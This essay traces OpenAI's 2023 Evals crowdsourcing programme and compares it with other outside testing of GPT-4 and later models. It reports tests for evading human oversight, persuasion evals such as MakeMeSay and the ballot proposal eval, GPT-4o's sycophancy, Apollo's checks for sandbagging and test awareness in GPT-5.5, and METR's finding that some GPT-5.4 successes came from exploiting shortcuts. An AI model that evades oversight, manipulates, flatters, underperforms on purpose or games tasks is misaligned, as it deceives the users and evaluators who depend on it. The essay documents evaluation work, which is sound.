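Most Evals contributors wrote their tests without programmatic access to GPT-4, and they began after OpenAI had released the model. Other outsiders used GPT-4 months earlier or had more help from OpenAI. The Evals contributors' one advantage was that they could publish everything they wrote.

### Four ways of testing GPT-4

More than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security tried to provoke dangerous behaviour from GPT-4 before its launch, while OpenAI could still change the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they tested "high-risk areas which require niche expertise to evaluate". An expert could also change tactics after each answer, whereas an eval sends the same prompts every time.

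The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, independently tested early versions of GPT-4. Beth Barnes, who led the work, wrote that ARC was looking for the ability to gain resources autonomously and evade human oversight. OpenAI reported in the system card, a document on GPT-4's risks, that the model was ineffective at this. However, ARC could not train the model further for the task and did not test the version that OpenAI released.

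Researchers who wanted subsidized API access applied to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program before testing, while Evals contributors had to finish a test before earning access.

| Group | Timing | Access to GPT-4 | Who chose the questions | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited experts | Before release | Early versions | Experts, in fields OpenAI selected | OpenAI published a summary |
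| ARC | Before release | Early versions, without fine-tuning | ARC | ARC and OpenAI both published accounts |
| Researcher Access Program | After release | API at a reduced price | Researchers | Researchers |
| Evals contributors | After release | Usually no API access until a merge | Contributors, within OpenAI's criteria | Contributors, but OpenAI decided what entered the registry |

Researchers had asked the public to find failures in language models before OpenAI did. In Build It, Break It, a research contest held in 2017, some teams built language systems and others wrote pairs of slightly different sentences to make those systems fail. Dynabench, a website that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, let people type in an example, see the model's answer at once and keep trying until the model got one wrong. Other people then checked the examples. By contrast, Evals contributors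 without GPT-4 access had to guess what the model would get wrong.

### What a merged eval could show

A merged eval could show that GPT-4 repeatedly failed on a fixed set of prompts, provided the eval's reference answers were right. OpenAI's engineers could run the same test after changing the model and see whether the score improved.

Outsiders can no longer repeat those tests on the original model. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version, on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. It scheduled the June 2023 version and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which contributors had used for trial runs, to shut down on 23 October 2026.

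A merged eval could not show whether GPT-4 was safe to release. OpenAI had already released it and wanted tasks on which it failed, whereas an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities wants to know whether a model can succeed at a harmful task. If GPT-4 had scored 95% on a test of some dangerous skill, the 90% rule would have counted against merging the test. A contributor could have avoided this by counting refusals as correct, but the test would then have measured the model's willingness to help rather than its ability.

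Most evals also made little effort to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. A typical Evals sample, by comparison, gave the model one prompt and one chance to answer, so a model that scored low might still have succeeded with more time or better tools.

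Merging an eval also did not commit OpenAI to fixing the failure it showed. On launch day, a user of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, suggested submitting three existing safety benchmarks to Evals: ETHICS, Anthropic's Model-Written Evals, and Helpful, Honest, & Harmless Alignment. It is unclear whether anyone submitted them or OpenAI merged them. OpenAI did reuse some academic datasets in the repository, including Social IQA, which tests common sense about social situations.

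Model-Written Evals included questions about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, more than two years after Anthropic published them, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was too sycophantic. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, criticised the company for not having run the right tests in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025). OpenAI could have used public sycophancy tests whether or not they were in its Evals registry.

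OpenAI found that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, in GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its reported results. It also found that the training data contained a minority of the exam questions it used to test the model. For each exam, OpenAI reported the lower of the model's scores with and without those questions.

Evals submissions carried the same risk, because a pull request was public as soon as someone opened it, even if OpenAI later rejected it. METR, which grew out of ARC's evaluation team, later asked people who wrote tasks for it to keep the instructions and solutions off the public web. OpenAI now recommends private or newly written tasks for outside evaluations where possible.

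### The tests OpenAI added

OpenAI's staff and contractors later added more complex tests to the repository, several of them about manipulation. According to a profile of Steven Adler published by MATS, an AI safety research programme, many of the dangerous-capability tests from Adler's team are in the repository's "elsuite" folder.

One of them, the ballot proposal eval, measures political persuasion. A model explains a real Californian ballot measure to a second model, which plays a voter. The first model has secret instructions to persuade the voter to choose yes or no. After five exchanges the voter decides, and a model with no persuasive ability should get the assigned result about half the time. Jason Yuan and Noa Nabeshima did most of the work, with guidance from Adler, James Aung, Rosie Campbell and Jade Leung.

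A full run with gpt-4-32k in both roles used about 2.5 million tokens, which would have cost between $150 and $300 at the model's launch prices. A simple eval with 100 samples cost a few cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Few volunteers would have paid $150 or more to develop a test in the hope of getting access.

MakeMeSay combines persuasion with strategy. The model under test has to get another model, which plays a human, to say a secret codeword in conversation, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Dane Sherburn wrote MakeMeSay as an OpenAI contractor, according to his personal website.

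OpenAI used the MakeMeSay test in the system card for o1, a model it released in 2024. According to Inspect Evals' *MakeMeSay*, GPT-4o won 30% of 1,600 games and o1 won 40%. A volunteer who rebuilt the test for Inspect Evals got 35% for GPT-4o, but from only 20 games. The true rate could plausibly be between about 18% and 57%, so the result is only a rough check that the new version works like the original.

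These tests needed custom code to run conversations between models. OpenAI was not accepting custom code from outsiders, so a volunteer could not have submitted a similar test under the published rules.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's team reused simpler evals from the registry. The eval Already Said That tests whether a model can remember which words it has seen while answering unrelated questions. Giulio Starace, who did most of the work on it, took those questions from four existing evals, including one about which of two things is heavier. Outsiders probably wrote those four evals, and if so, their work served a purpose they had not planned.

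### Newer repositories and the hosted platform

OpenAI moved other tests out of the Evals repository. In April 2024 it published simple-evals, a small set of programs for reproducing the benchmark scores it reported for its models, and said it was not accepting new evals there. It keeps tests of more advanced abilities in another repository, *Frontier Evals*. OpenAI did not offer model access for contributions to either one.

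Customers used OpenAI's hosted Evals platform to test prompts and models for their own products, and their tests did not go into the public registry. In April 2025 OpenAI added an API that let customers create and run tests from their own programs as well as through the dashboard. It also worked with other companies' models that supported OpenAI's request format, as The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing* explains.

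On 3 June 2026, OpenAI told customers that it would make existing evals on the platform read-only on 31 October and shut down the dashboard and API on 30 November. On 18 November, it listed the platform as read-only, with the same shutdown date. That date has passed, but there is no known public confirmation that the shutdown happened on schedule.

OpenAI recommended Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, as a replacement. OpenAI (2026) had announced in March that it was buying the company behind the tool, subject to the usual closing conditions. It is unclear whether the purchase has gone through. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would remain open source, and said it had reached more than 350,000 developers.

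In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) told customers to recreate their tests in Promptfoo by hand and warned that some scores might differ. Users of the 2023 framework do not have this problem, because they can keep the software and data on their own computers.

The shutdown notice did not cover the GitHub repository, which was still public on 22 November 2026, but OpenAI seems to have done little with it recently. When Ecosyste.ms copied the repository's record in May 2025, the last change was on 18 December 2024 and 145 issues were open. Star History recorded no changes in the week to 22 November 2026, although 39 more people starred the project. These are only two snapshots, so OpenAI may have made changes between them.

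### Outside evaluation today

OpenAI now gives selected outside organisations much deeper access than it gave Evals contributors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how these organisations tested early versions of GPT-5. Some used versions with fewer safeguards, to see what the model could do when it did not refuse. Others could read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer.

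This access can change how evaluators interpret a score. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, which suggests it was not deliberately underperforming. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning, which an ordinary Evals score would not have recorded, and found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test in 52% of samples, compared with none in the control versions.

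METR also found problems by checking how a model had reached its results. It measures how long a task would take a person and estimates the length of task that a model can complete reliably. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate was about six hours when those successes were not counted.

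In return for deeper access, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and let OpenAI review and approve their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One contract excerpt treats even an assessor's own work as confidential if it came from using an unreleased model. Another exempts noncommercial research on publicly released versions. An Evals contributor, by contrast, could post a test and its results without asking OpenAI.

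OpenAI now offers to pay all its outside assessors, sometimes in API credits, and says payment never depends on the results. In 2023, a contributor's chance of getting GPT-4 access depended on how the model did on their eval, because OpenAI wanted evals that GPT-4 failed.

OpenAI has also been more open about how it responds to some other outside advice than about how it handled Evals submissions. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it asked outside experts to review its method for estimating how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it. OpenAI changed the method after their feedback, published the recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. There was no comparable public record for Evals submissions.

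Even selected assessors may not get enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often receive limited model access, little information and too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

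Inspect Evals kept more of the 2023 offer's volunteer approach. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the project's first eight months, when it collected more than 70 evals. Volunteer engineers worked in groups of five to ten for five weeks, under a project manager. They mostly adapted published tests instead of inventing their own. The manager and another volunteer reviewed each volunteer's plan before programming began.

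The volunteers then ran part of the test on a leading model and compared the score with the published one. They had to investigate any difference of more than 5%. This comparison could catch errors in the new version of a test, but not in the original. Running the tests was expensive, so they often ran only 10–20% of the samples or stopped after spending $100. The UK AI Security Institute funded the development, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer groups.

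An individual with a new idea for an eval had a better chance with OpenAI in 2023 than with Inspect Evals. Under its *Technical Contribution Guide*, Inspect Evals gives priority to evals from established organisations and generally does not accept individuals' designs that have not been published or used elsewhere. By September 2026, it accepted pull requests only from contributors it had approved in advance, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). Anyone can still report a fault or apply to list an eval that they host elsewhere.
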